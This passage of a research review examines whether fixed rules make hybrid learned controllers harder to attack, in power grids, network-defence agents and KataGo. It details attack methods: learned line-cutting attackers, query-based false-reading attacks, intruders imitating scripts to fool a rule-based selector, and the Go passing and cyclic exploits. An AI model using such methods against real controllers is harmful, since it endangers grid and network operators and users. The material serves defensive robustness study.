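The training reward reinforces the same division. If $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest loading, the reward for each step is $2 - \rho_{\max}$ when $\rho_{\max}$ is below a safety threshold of 0.95 and $2 - 2\rho_{\max}$ otherwise, so it drops from about 1.05 to 0.1 at the threshold. Chauhan and colleagues suggest a lower $\tau$ for grids under severe attack, which would make the controller use the neural network more often.

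The table shows scores in the robustness track. The competition kept one set of scenarios hidden from entrants and published the other.

| Agent | Hidden scenarios | Published scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.34 |
| Expert rules | 22.53 | 51.44 |
| Third-placed entry | 45 | 53.96 |
| Second-placed entry | 52.42 | 3.96 |
| Winning entry | 61.05 | 61.06 |
| PowRL | 61.48 | 59.69 |

PowRL came out after the competition and narrowly beat the winner on the hidden scenarios. It beat the expert rules by 39 points on one set and 8 on the other, so the benefit of adding a neural network depended heavily on the scenarios. Chauhan and colleagues did not report a version of PowRL without its rules, so the rules' own contribution is unknown. The opponent cut heavily loaded lines at random times and did not adapt to the agent.

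### Rules and learning under the same opponent

*Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) makes the comparison that the PowRL results lack. It starts from the team Binbinchen's second-placed entry, which contains a rule-based agent, the Tutor, and a learned one, the Senior.

The Tutor is a rule-based agent that does nothing while the highest loading is below 0.9. Otherwise, it simulates each of 208 actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted maximum loading. It also reconnects lines when it can. A network, the Junior, learns to imitate the Tutor, and the Senior is warm-started from the Junior's weights and trained further with PPO. The Junior's first choice matched the Tutor's only about 37% of the time, although the Tutor's action was among its top 20 in 92% of cases. The finished Senior keeps the 0.9 threshold and the reconnection rule.

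Lehna and colleagues gave the Tutor two more rules. The first gives priority to actions that would keep the grid stable even if another line failed, and it added 300 actions. Under the second, the agent checks whether to return substations to their original layout when the highest loading falls below 0.8. They ran every agent on 24 scenarios with 30 random seeds.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
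| Do nothing | 0 |
| Older expert system | 26.45 |
| Original Tutor | 38.44 |
| Tutor with the line-failure rule | 41.88 |
| Tutor with both new rules | 48.90 |
| Senior with both new rules | 49.12 |

The two new rules raised the Tutor's score by more than 10 points. Replacing its search with a trained network added 0.22 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.85). But the network was clearly faster, because the Tutor has to simulate hundreds of actions one after another.

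In this test, a rule-based agent called the Tutor and a learned agent faced the same hostile opponent, and neither withstood it better. The result is only weak evidence about deception, because the opponent cut lines more or less at random and did not alter the readings. The Tutor is also not strictly a decision tree, since it uses two fixed cutoffs to determine when to act but a simulator to choose the action.

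In one July scenario, the Tutor kept switching the grid's layout back and forth, and Lehna and colleagues suspect that the loading was hovering around the 0.9 cutoff. The Senior had the same cutoff but stayed steadier, apparently because it had found a better action earlier. An attacker who could nudge loadings around 0.9 might be able to cause this switching deliberately.

Other results suggest that much of the performance comes from rules and search. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the agents that placed second and third in the 2022 competition used no learning. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, combined Monte Carlo tree search with a fixed activation threshold of 0.98 on a small grid with 14 substations. Their best version survived 98.43% of the 8,064 steps, compared with 91.80% for a strong PPO agent that also had supporting rules. A version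 that searched without learned guidance still averaged 7,220 steps (about 89.5%). They concluded that reinforcement learning alone is not enough for this task. These figures measure performance when no one is trying to manipulate the controller.

### An attacker that learns which line to cut

Pan and colleagues replaced the random opponent with a trained one, a PPO network that observed the grid. Because its reward was the negative of the victim's, it learned which line to disconnect and when. It could disconnect one line at a time, at most once every 50 steps, and could choose from about a sixth of the lines. Pan and colleagues excluded lines whose loss causes an immediate blackout. The attacker did not falsify any readings.

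The attacks targeted the winners of both 2020 competitions, the KAIST and PARL agents. The table shows how many steps each agent survived on average. A run could last at most 864 steps, or three days. The rows are not comparable with each other because the test grids differed.

| Victim | No attack | Random line cuts | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST, 14 substations | 813 | 343 | 160 |
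| KAIST, 36 substations | 738 | 55 | 35 |
| PARL, 36 substations | 864 | 104 | 7 |

In most runs, the learned attacker caused a blackout by cutting a single line. On the larger grid, it lowered the KAIST agent's score from 41.2 to −80.8, on a scale where doing nothing on an undisturbed grid earns 0. Random cuts alone lowered the score to −67.6, so most of the loss came from losing lines rather than from the attacker's choices. Those choices mattered much more for the PARL agent.

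The attacks also worked against agents that the attacker had not been trained against. An attacker trained against the KAIST agent reduced the score of the NANYANG agent, the third-placed entry in the first 2020 competition, from 2.7 to −64.9, while one trained against the NANYANG agent reduced it only to −50.6. Pan and colleagues infer that the attackers had learned which lines are critical to the grid, and not just the peculiarities of one agent. If so, keeping an agent's rules or network secret would do little to protect it.

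#### What adversarial training recovered

Pan and colleagues then trained the KAIST agent for 100 rounds without an attacker and another 100 against their learned attacker, which stayed fixed. The table compares the resulting agent with an ordinarily trained KAIST agent on the larger grid.

| Attack in the test | Score, ordinary training | Score, adversarial training | Steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
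| None | 41.2 | 56.3 | 738 → 864 |
| Random | −72.1 | −24.1 | 65 → 308 |
| Random, favouring loaded lines | −72.9 | −16.3 | 44 → 419 |
| Learned | −76.5 | −39.0 | 46 → 333 |

The retrained agent survived about seven times as long under the learned attack, but still lasted less than 40% of a full run. It also did better when nobody attacked. Training the agent against random cuts made it slightly worse against the learned attacker, at −85.7. Pan and colleagues did not report training a new attacker against the improved agent, so the gains may shrink against an adaptive attack.

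#### Which part of the hybrids failed

Pan and colleagues describe their victims only as reinforcement learning agents, but the survey by van der Sar and colleagues shows that all three competition entries contained fixed rules. The KAIST agent had an activation threshold and left line switching to the reconnection rule. The PARL agent had a threshold and the rule for returning to the original layout. Chauhan and colleagues add that it used fixed sequences of actions at three substations during heavy overloads. The NANYANG agent had a threshold and two learned policies, and it used the second if simulation showed that the first had no good action. Neither Pan and colleagues nor the survey describes fixed rules in the fourth victim, a simple baseline agent.

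The attack acted on the grid, so it affected both the rules and the network. In one example from Pan and colleagues, cutting a single line pushed three others over their limits. Loadings above 1 exceed all of these agents' thresholds, so the gate must have activated the network, as its designers intended. An attacker who can cut lines can therefore activate the network through the attack itself.

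The reconnection rule may not have had time to help. Lehna and colleagues explain that in the robustness track, an agent had to wait at least ten steps before reconnecting a line that had been forced out of service. If the same delay applied in Pan and colleagues' test, the PARL agent usually failed before the wait was over, since it survived only seven steps on average.

Adversarial training changed the network's weights and, as far as the method description shows, left the rules unchanged. The improvement from 46 to 333 steps therefore suggests that the original network had often chosen badly when better choices were available. The remaining failures could come from the network, from a gate that activated it too late, or from attacks that no controller could have survived.

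The study can't separate these causes because it does not record which part was in control before each blackout. It also reports no results under the learned attack for a rule-based agent or one that does nothing. The hybrids failed under this attack despite having some fixed rules, but the study does not show whether they would have done better or worse without those rules.

### A rule that stops attacks from starting

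A fixed rule can also defeat the opponent by exploiting how the opponent works. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller built for the 2026 competition without a learned decision rule. The controller proposes actions using approximate formulas and optimisation, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. It completed 189 of 208 test scenarios on a grid with 118 substations.

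The opponent in that competition attacks each region of the grid on a hidden schedule, but it cancels an attack if any line it could target in that region is already out of service. Cancelled attacks still use up slots in the schedule. The controller therefore keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever loadings are low enough. A real attacker would have no reason to cancel, and a grid with a line deliberately out of service in every region could be easier to bring down. Krame Kadurha and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit depends on the benchmark's rule. A high score against a known opponent can therefore reflect how well the designers understood that opponent.

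### False readings

Cutting a line takes physical access or control of the switching equipment. Changing the numbers the controller receives may be easier, and it tests more directly whether fixed rules make a controller harder to deceive.

#### An unlearned controller beside learned ones

*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on learned and non-learned controllers with the same task, keeping voltages within limits by adjusting generators and batteries. The non-learned controller used *model predictive control*, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem based on an approximate model of the grid. The learned controllers were trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and A2C.

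The attacker could change the readings by up to 5% and knew nothing about the controller's inner workings, but could query it. To find out which way to push reading $i$, it tried values slightly above and below the true one and measured the effect on its goal $L$, which was to move the controller's action as far as possible from the original:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(s + h e_i) - L(s - h e_i)}{2h}$$

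Here $s$ is the list of readings, $h$ is a small step and $e_i$ selects the reading to change. The attacker then moved every reading in the direction of the sign of $\hat g_i$, as FGSM does, and repeated the process. This took less than half a second per decision. The table gives average rewards, and values closer to zero are better.

| Grid and controller | No attack | Random errors | Targeted errors |
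|---|---|---|---|
| 6 nodes, unlearned | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 nodes, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 nodes, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 nodes, unlearned | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 nodes, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 nodes, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the small grid, the learned controllers did better than the unlearned one before the attack began but much worse during it. On the larger grid, targeted errors lowered the unlearned controller's score by about 1 point, A2C's by almost 7 and PPO's by more than 12. The results varied widely between test samples, and PPO scored better on the larger grid with random errors than without, but the gap between the learned and unlearned controllers under targeted errors is large.

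This is some of the best evidence that an unlearned controller can withstand false readings better than a learned one, but it does not transfer directly to decision trees. Model predictive control adjusts its output gradually and uses a model of the grid's physics, whereas a tree switches abruptly at its cutoffs. The experiment also tested each controller only on its own.

Chen and colleagues used the same attack on a learned agent in the L2RPN environment. The attack reduced the agent's average reward from 202 to 42, while random errors reduced it to 169. The agent was weak even without an attack, surviving only about 18 steps on average, so the result is weak evidence about the competition winners.

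#### False readings against a hybrid

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) reports the most direct test of a hybrid grid controller. The test altered the readings given to the agent built by Lehna and colleagues, without changing the grid itself. A gradient-based attack hardly changed the agent's actions. A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning to choose what to alter, cut both reward and survival time to less than 30% of their normal levels.

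One possible reason for the difference is the gate, which gives a gradient attack nothing to follow while loadings are under 0.9.

Tjhay and colleagues do not report whether their attack caused the gate or the network to make the wrong decision, and either is possible. If every reading is 3% too low, a highest true loading of 0.92 reaches the agent as 0.89, and the agent leaves the grid alone when it should act. A true loading of 1.05 reaches it as about 1.02, so the gate still activates the network, and the attack succeeds only if the network then chooses a bad action. Recording the gate's decisions with true and false readings would distinguish the two cases. Without that record, the experiment shows that a hybrid with fixed rules can be badly deceived, but it does not show whether the rules failed.

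#### Attacks on learned microgrid controllers

*Impact Analysis of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Wide-Area Microgrid Control* (2025) covers a wider range of attacks on a DQN agent that keeps voltage and frequency stable in a *microgrid*, a small grid that can run independently. The attacks included false data, backdoors, spoofed signals and tampering with rewards. Subtle attacks that depended on the grid's state degraded control while evading conventional monitoring. Large sensor errors left the controller unable to observe the grid but were easier for operators to notice. Coordinated attacks on several channels at once were also severe and made frequency and voltage temporarily unstable.

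*Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids* (Taher and Sarwat, 2026) examines a similar danger where several learned controllers share measurements and rewards. Both studies concern learned control without a fixed-rule fallback. They support adding some protection around a learned policy, but they don't test whether a decision tree would provide it.

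### A known controller as a fallback

Veith, Logemann and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Game*, built a hybrid in which a conventional voltage controller can take over from a learned policy. The conventional controller is a formula and not a tree. It lowers the output of reactive power, which helps to set the voltage, when the voltage $V$ is above its target of 1, and raises it when the voltage is below:

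$$q_{t+1} = \big[q_t - D(V_t - 1)\big]^+$$

Here $q$ is the reactive power, $D$ sets the size of each correction, and the brackets keep the result within what the equipment can deliver.

At each step, both the formula and the learned policy propose an action. A component called the *discriminator* uses a grid model to predict how well each would work. It compares smoothed averages of these predictions so that one good or bad proposal does not make control flip back and forth. The learned policy can also train on the formula's actions.

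In a simulated medium-voltage grid, the hybrid never broke the grid's operating rules, even during training, while a learned policy on its own broke them repeatedly as it explored. The hybrid also learned faster and reached higher final performance. Veith and colleagues present this as work in progress and leave adversarial agents to future work, so their safety results cover only ordinary operation.

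The smoothing could be a weakness under attack. With $u$ for the newest prediction, $y$ for the current average and $t$ for a smoothing constant, each update is

$$y_{\text{new}} = y + \frac{u - y}{t}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that $t$ is 100, the learned policy's average is 0.95 and the formula's stays at 0.90. If an attacker makes the learned policy's proposals so bad that the model rates them at 0.2, the average takes seven steps to fall below 0.90, and the bad proposals go through until then. False readings could be even worse, because the discriminator predicts the results of both proposals from the same readings. A false voltage could make a harmful proposal look like the better one, and the hybrid would then keep the learned policy in control instead of switching to the fallback.

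## Evidence from computer-network defence agents

A network defence agent faces an attacker even in normal operation, because its job is to find and remove intruders on a computer network. A good score does not show that the agent is hard to manipulate, since the intruders in most tests follow a script and never study the defender. These agents also use fixed rules differently from the power-grid controllers. In some of them, a rule selects between learned policies based on the intruder's behaviour, so an intruder can influence the choice without falsifying any readings.

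### CAGE Challenge 2

Much of this research uses CAGE Challenge 2, a 2022 competition to defend a simulated factory network. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes the network's three sections: users' computers, the servers that support them, and the factory's operational computers, which include one critical server. The intruder starts with control of one user's computer and tries to reach and disrupt the critical server.

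At each step, the defender picks one of 145 actions. It can inspect a computer, set up a decoy service that wastes the intruder's time, remove an intruder who has only user-level access, or restore a computer to a clean state. Restoring works even against an intruder with administrator access, but it costs a point. The reward at each step is

$$R = -0.1\,(h-1) - v - b - 10\,m,$$

where $h$ and $v$ are the numbers of ordinary computers and servers that the intruder controls as an administrator, $b$ is 1 if the defender restores a computer, and $m$ is 1 if the intruder disrupts the critical server. The formula uses $h-1$ because the defender can never clear the intruder's first computer. A perfect total is 0.

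The two active intruders follow scripts. B-line has the network's layout and takes the shortest route to the critical server. Meander lacks the layout and tries to take over every computer in one section before moving to the next. A third intruder, Sleep, does nothing, and almost every defender scored a perfect 0 against it.

Participants submitted eighteen defenders, which Kiely and colleagues sort into four classes. Single-agent entries use one neural network throughout. Hierarchical entries use a selector to choose among several learned policies, for example one trained against each intruder. In ensembles, several networks vote on each action. The only entry without deep reinforcement learning used Monte Carlo tree search, but it was too slow to finish the evaluation and scored lowest. The table gives average totals over 100 steps for the best-placed and lowest-placed entries in the other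 classes. These averages are the midpoints of the published confidence intervals.

| Class | Best entry, B-line | Best entry, Meander | Lowest entry, B-line | Lowest entry, Meander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −13.8 | −16.6 | −17.4 | −57.7 |
| Ensemble | −11.4 | −19.4 | −24.0 | −67.9 |
| Single agent | −19.6 | −18.7 | −54.0 | −28.7 |

The winning and fourth-placed entries both combined a hierarchical design with some hand-written rules. No entry relied on hand-written rules alone, so the competition does not show how well a plain decision tree would have done.

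### What two leading defenders did

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025), Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues reran two of the entries and recorded the true state of every computer before and after each action. CardiffUni's winning entry mostly inspected computers and tried to remove intruders, while Mindrake's third-placed entry mostly set up decoys. Both usually cleared an intruder from a computer within one or two steps.

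Removal works only on a computer where the intruder has user-level access. About 56% of the winner's actions were removals, but only 0.26% of its actions were removals on such a computer, so fewer than one removal in 200 could have succeeded. Both defenders also restored computers more often than they needed to. In about 65% to 70% of these restorations, the intruder had only user-level access, so a removal would have worked without losing a point.

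A fixed rule could correct this second habit by prescribing removal for user-level access and restoration for administrator access. Applying it would require knowing the intruder's level of access, which the defender cannot always see.

The scripted intruders were also inefficient. About 40% of their service scans targeted computers they had already scanned. When an attack on a service failed, they tended to repeat it, which makes decoys look more effective than they would be against an intruder that learns. Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the attacks that would have given immediate administrator access. In the later CAGE Challenge 4, intruders can check whether a service is a decoy.

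### A rule that chooses the specialist

Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a hierarchical defender whose selector can be a fixed rule. They trained one PPO policy against Meander and two alternatives against B-line. They then mapped the first few moves of each intruder and noticed that Meander spreads out while B-line goes deep. If $n$ is the number of different computers that the intruder scans in the first four steps, the rule is

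$$\text{specialist} = \begin{cases} \text{Meander's} & \text{if } n \ge 2 \\ \text{B-line's} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This rule is a decision tree with one test. The defender applies it once, at the fourth step, to choose a learned specialist, which picks the actions until the episode ends. The rule does not forbid any action.

The rule identified the intruder correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. A learned selector that kept a table of past observations and updated its guesses by trial and error did too, so this accuracy did not require a fixed rule. A neural selector that chose again at every step was right only 30.3% of the time against B-line and 42.9% against Meander.

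However, the neural selector's mistakes lowered the defender's score surprisingly little. With the same pair of specialists, the defender averaged −21.21 against Meander with the neural selector and −17.32 with the rule. Against B-line, the two were almost equal. This is probably because the neural selector kept switching between specialists, so the right one regularly had a chance to repair the damage. If a rule that decides only once picks the wrong specialist, the right one never gets that chance.

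### Imitating another intruder

An intruder who knows the rule could act like B-line for four steps and then explore like Meander. Foley and colleagues did not test this, but they tested each specialist against the intruder it had not trained for. The table gives average totals over 100 steps.

| Specialist in control | Against B-line | Against Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Trained against Meander | −24.91 | −17.71 |
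| Trained against B-line, first version | −14.43 | −145.26 |
| Trained against B-line, second version | −12.95 | −269.64 |

These scores suggest that an intruder who explored like Meander but faced the B-line specialist would do about 8 to 15 times as much damage. The real gain could be smaller, because the intruder would have to spend four steps imitating B-line and then continue from wherever those steps had led. An intruder who imitated Meander and then attacked like B-line would gain much less, since Meander's specialist scores −24.91 against B-line.

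Under these assumptions, a designer worried about imitation might do better without the rule. Suppose that honest intruders are B-line or Meander equally often. Always using Meander's specialist would then cost about 6 points per episode compared with choosing the right one (21.31 against 15.33). Against an imitator, it would save about 252 points compared with the second B-line specialist. If a share $p$ of intruders are imitators, dropping the rule pays off when

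$$252\,p > 6\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 2.3%. The rule improves the average against honest intruders but makes the worst case much worse.

### Intruders who change tactics

A defender can also keep checking its choice of specialist. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (2024) does this with a behaviour tree that contains learned components. On each step, the tree checks whether its current strategy still fits the intruder and chooses a new one if it does not. It then decides whether to set up a decoy, inspect a computer or repel the intruder, and carries out that operation.

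The tree's order of steps stays the same during operation, and a fixed rule places the decoys. The other main decisions are learned. A neural network reads the last five observations and labels the intruder as B-line or Meander, and two PPO policies choose the responses.

An evolutionary program found the tree's structure using a simplified game about containing a fire on a network of ten points. It generated trees, scored them on how much of the network they could observe, how little of it burned and how few nodes they had, then kept and recombined the best. The best tree scored the same as one the researchers wrote by hand.

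The test used an intruder that starts as Meander and becomes B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30.

| Defender | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| CardiffUni's winning entry, which identifies the intruder once | −32.03 |
| Behaviour tree with the learned detector | −19.56 |
| Behaviour tree told the exact moment of the switch | −17.84 |

The learned detector closed about 88% of the gap between the winning entry and a defender with perfect knowledge of the switch. Against intruders who never switched, the tree did slightly worse than the winning entry. The result supports repeated checking, but it provides little evidence on whether fixed rules are harder to fool, because a neural network detected the switch.

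The test also probably used the easier switch for the defender, from Meander to B-line. This switch leaves the defender using Meander's specialist against B-line, which was the milder mistake in the tests by Foley and colleagues. A switch from B-line to Meander would be a harder test, as would an intruder who switched repeatedly to keep the detector's identification out of date.

### Changed tactics and falsified observations

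The behaviour tree's claimed robustness is to intruders who change their tactics on the network, not to attackers who falsify what the defender sees. A detector that copes with changed tactics could still fail if false readings hid a real change or made it report one that never happened.

The closest evidence on missing or false readings is an experiment in which Foley and colleagues hid one type of information at a time from their specialists. Without information about the intruder's level of access to each computer, the average score of Meander's specialist fell from about −18 to −781.23. Without information about scans, it fell to −44.70. This was a test of which inputs mattered, not an attack, and an attacker might not be able to hide so much. But it shows how heavily the learned specialist depended on one type of reading.

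The fixed selector depends even more directly on the scan information. If Meander's scans are missing from the readings, $n$ stays below 2 and the rule picks the B-line specialist, which is the more damaging mistake. A designer could reduce this risk by making the Meander specialist the default and switching only on evidence of B-line. An attacker would then have to create false evidence as well as hide real evidence.

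### An intruder trained against the defender

For the master's thesis *The Art of Digital Deception*, Meijer (2024) trained an adversarial policy against a defender in the CAGE Challenge 2 network. The defender was a single PPO network with no hand-written rules. It had trained for four million steps against B-line and Meander, with a simulated legitimate user also active so that it would not treat all activity as hostile. Meijer raised the penalty for restoring a computer from 1 point to 5, so the scores are not comparable with those of the competition.

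The intruder could take only valid actions within the simulated network. It could not alter the defender's observations or see the defender's weights, but it could practise against a fixed copy of the defender for as long as it needed. It first trained for 600,000 steps against a passive defender and learned to reach the critical server, but it still could not get past the first section of the network when the real defender was active. It then trained for another two million steps against the real defender. The results below are from 1,000 episodes after that training.

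| Intruder | Defender's average reward | Episodes with administrator access to the critical server | Episodes with no disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 99.7% |
| Trained intruder | −119.3 | 99.7% | 59.4% |

In many of the remaining episodes, the defender restored the critical server just in time. When Meijer extended them from 100 steps to 150, the share of episodes with no disruption fell to 49.4%.

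The trained intruder sometimes distracted the defender with a less important part of the network while keeping its position in a more important one. This works because the defender can take only one action per step. A fixed rule that always dealt with the most important computer first might counter this, as long as the defender could see the intrusion there. But an intruder could then exploit the rule by keeping the defender busy at that computer.

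The thesis shows that a defence agent can get near-perfect results against scripted intruders and still have a serious weakness. It doesn't show whether rules would have removed the weakness or made it worse. Meijer suggests that the competition's winning entries might be more vulnerable because they are more specialised, but leaves this for future work. The experiment also covers only one victim, and some of the trained intruder's advantage may come from being more competent in general, since the scripts are so inefficient.

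### Restricting the defender to admissible responses

The defender in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to using rules as a shield. A graph lists the stages of an investigation and the permitted moves between them, and a mask blocks every other action. After a first alert, the defender must gather evidence before it can declare the threat dealt with. The graph comes from past network data, not from hand-written rules.

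Two learned policies then evaluate the permitted actions. One favours actions meant to stop threats, and the other opposes disruptive responses that lack evidence. If they disagree too much, or if the explanation's quality score is too low, the system passes the decision to a person.

On recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, the system raised false alarms in 1.8% of cases, while three existing detection methods did so in 8.4% to 11.2%. It missed about 4% of attacks (recall 0.961). The comparison does not isolate the effect of the restrictions, because the other methods differ in many ways. Recorded traffic also doesn't change in response to the defender, as a live intruder's would.

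The paper's guarantee depends on how accurate the learned graph is. If the chance of taking a wrongly permitted step is at most $\rho$ at each stage, the expected number of such steps over $T$ stages is at most $\rho T$. With $\rho = 0.02$ and $T = 50$, that is at most one on average. The guarantee holds only while the error stays within the assumed bound, and an attacker who poisons the historical data could push it higher.

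A second result shows why such restrictions do not protect against every kind of manipulation. If the system takes a disruptive action only when a basic detector recommends it and an extra check also approves, then on the same data it cannot produce more false alarms or stop more real attacks than the detector alone. An intruder who keeps the evidence weak could therefore benefit from the extra check, and one who keeps the two policies disagreeing could send a stream of cases to human staff.

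### A fixed rule above a learned defender

In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) report the most direct test of adding a rule to a learned network defender. They studied two learned defenders, KEEP and H-MARL, in the larger CAGE Challenge 4, where several agents each defend part of the network. They first changed the scripted intruder so that it gained administrator access faster, returned to computers it already controlled and spent more of its time doing damage. Both defenders then lost about six times as many points as before.

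They then added a fixed supervisory rule that ordered the responsible agent to restore any computer where the intruder was present, with at least 32 steps between orders to the same agent. The last two columns show how much of the additional loss the rule recovered.

| Defender | Standard intruder | Damaging intruder | Recovered, orders sent at any time | Recovered, orders sent only to idle agents |
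|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −187.32 | −1,115.65 | 48.7% | 67.3% |
| H-MARL | −136.43 | −842.76 | 14.0% | 58.7% |

The timing mattered because actions take several steps in this simulator, which silently discards any order sent to a busy agent. When the rule ignored this, only 60.5% of its orders to KEEP's agents and 35.8% of its orders to H-MARL's took effect. The rule also waited 32 steps after a discarded order, as if the order had worked. A rule can therefore make the right decision and still have its order discarded, and an intruder who keeps the agents busy could make this happen more often.

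The rule helped little against the standard intruder. Even with correct timing, it gained KEEP only 12.5 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero, and made no clear difference for H-MARL.

These results are good evidence that a simple fixed rule can limit the damage when a learned defender faces an intruder it was not trained against. They are not evidence that the rule resists deception, because Rice and colleagues gave it the true state of the network, including the intruder's location at all times. No real defender has that information. The intruder that caused the damage also followed a script, so it did not adapt to the rule.

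The same study found that small differences between published scores can be due to chance. KEEP chooses its actions partly at random, and its average score over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The top two entries on the challenge's leaderboard are only 4.65 points apart. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) address the quality of such tests more generally in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, which turns the findings of a November 2025 workshop into guidelines for building simulated networks and evaluating defenders. It also presents a framework for analysing how a simulator's interface relates to real systems.

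## Evidence from a hard-coded rule in Go programs

The closest thing to a before-and-after test of adding a fixed rule to a learned policy comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy that beat KataGo, then the strongest freely available Go program. They wrote a rule to block the attack and trained a new adversary against the protected program. The rule fully blocked the original attack, but the new adversary won almost every game by exploiting a different weakness.

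### Go and KataGo

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player's score is then the number of their stones on the board plus the number of empty points that only their stones surround.

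Human players normally agree at the end of a game which stones could not have survived, and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments remove such stones only where the opponent's surrounding stones are *pass-alive*, meaning that nobody could capture them even if their owner passed on every remaining turn. Anywhere else, a single stray stone can prevent the opponent from scoring a whole region that is otherwise empty.

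Like AlphaGo, KataGo combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, so without the added rule it is not a hybrid controller. The network learned by playing against itself. For any position, it gives each move a probability $\hat\pi$ and estimates who will win. The search then explores continuations, and each *visit* adds one position to its tree. From position $x$, it follows the move to the position $c$ with the highest value of

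$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)},$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average estimate for $c$ and the positions explored beyond it, $S$ counts those positions, and $\alpha$ sets how much the search favours moves it has rarely tried. (On the opponent's turns, it looks for the moves that are worst for KataGo.) KataGo then tends to play the move with the most visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human above 128 visits per move.

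### The passing attack

The adversary was a smaller program of the same kind. It started with random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could query that network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights or gradients. Training began against an old version of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games.

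The adversary learned to secure one corner and scatter stones over the rest of the board. KataGo's network rated the game as won, and KataGo passed. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game while its scattered stones still kept KataGo from scoring the territory around them. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, the network put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last move, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. The adversary was a poor Go player, and a novice on the research team beat it easily.

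A person might also pass in such a position, expecting the opponent to concede the stray stones. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under the computer rules, and that they had set it to use those rules and turned off its optional features for human-style play. The pass was therefore a mistake.

A little search prevented most of these losses. At 8 visits per move, the adversary won 15.3% of games, or 87.8% if it also simulated KataGo's search. At 16 visits, even the version with the simulation won only 8%, and at 32 the attack no longer worked. Search probably helps because the trap is only two moves deep. When the search explores a pass followed by the opponent's pass, it reaches the end of the game and uses the actual score instead of the network's estimate.

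### The rule and what it cost

Wang and colleagues changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result. In the notation for masks, with $o$ for the current board, the rule is

$$m(o,\text{pass}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all of KataGo's legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An algorithm from 1976 finds the pass-alive groups exactly, without a neural network. The mask acts after the search, so neither the network nor the search can override it. The code also stops KataGo from playing inside its own pass-alive territory, because a program that is not allowed to pass could otherwise fill that territory with its own stones and lose it.

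With the rule in place, the passing adversary lost all 1,000 test games against KataGo without search. The rule also stopped a simple scripted attack that played random moves near the edge of the board. Without the rule, that script had won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search.

The protection made KataGo slightly weaker in ordinary play. Without search, the protected version won 456 of 1,000 games against the unprotected one. When both used 2,048 visits, it won 461 of 1,000. It also kept playing after the result was clear, which would annoy a human opponent.

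### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained another adversary from scratch, this time against the protected program. At first it won by luring KataGo into building a large group with few liberties. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the computing needed to reach this stage at 164 days on a V100 graphics processor, compared with 20.4 days for the passing attack. The rule may therefore have made beating KataGo without search take about eight times as much computing. Some of the increase could instead be because the new adversary began training against much weaker versions of KataGo.

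With more training, the adversary developed the *cyclic attack*. It places a small group that looks doomed and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A person who has played for a few months could often save the ring. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggests that as information travels around the ring inside the network, the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and so evaluates the ring as safe.

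The table shows how often each adversary won with the rule off and on.

| Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Rule off | Rule on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing | No search | 99.9% | 0% |
| Cyclic | No search | 100% | 100% |
| Cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | 95.7% |

The rule has no effect on the cyclic attack because KataGo's mistakes in those games are ordinary stone placements, which the mask permits. The small difference at 4,096 visits could be due to chance. The network already had this weakness before the rule was added, and the rule only led the adversary's training to find it. Against the best attack found, KataGo without search did as badly with the rule as without it.

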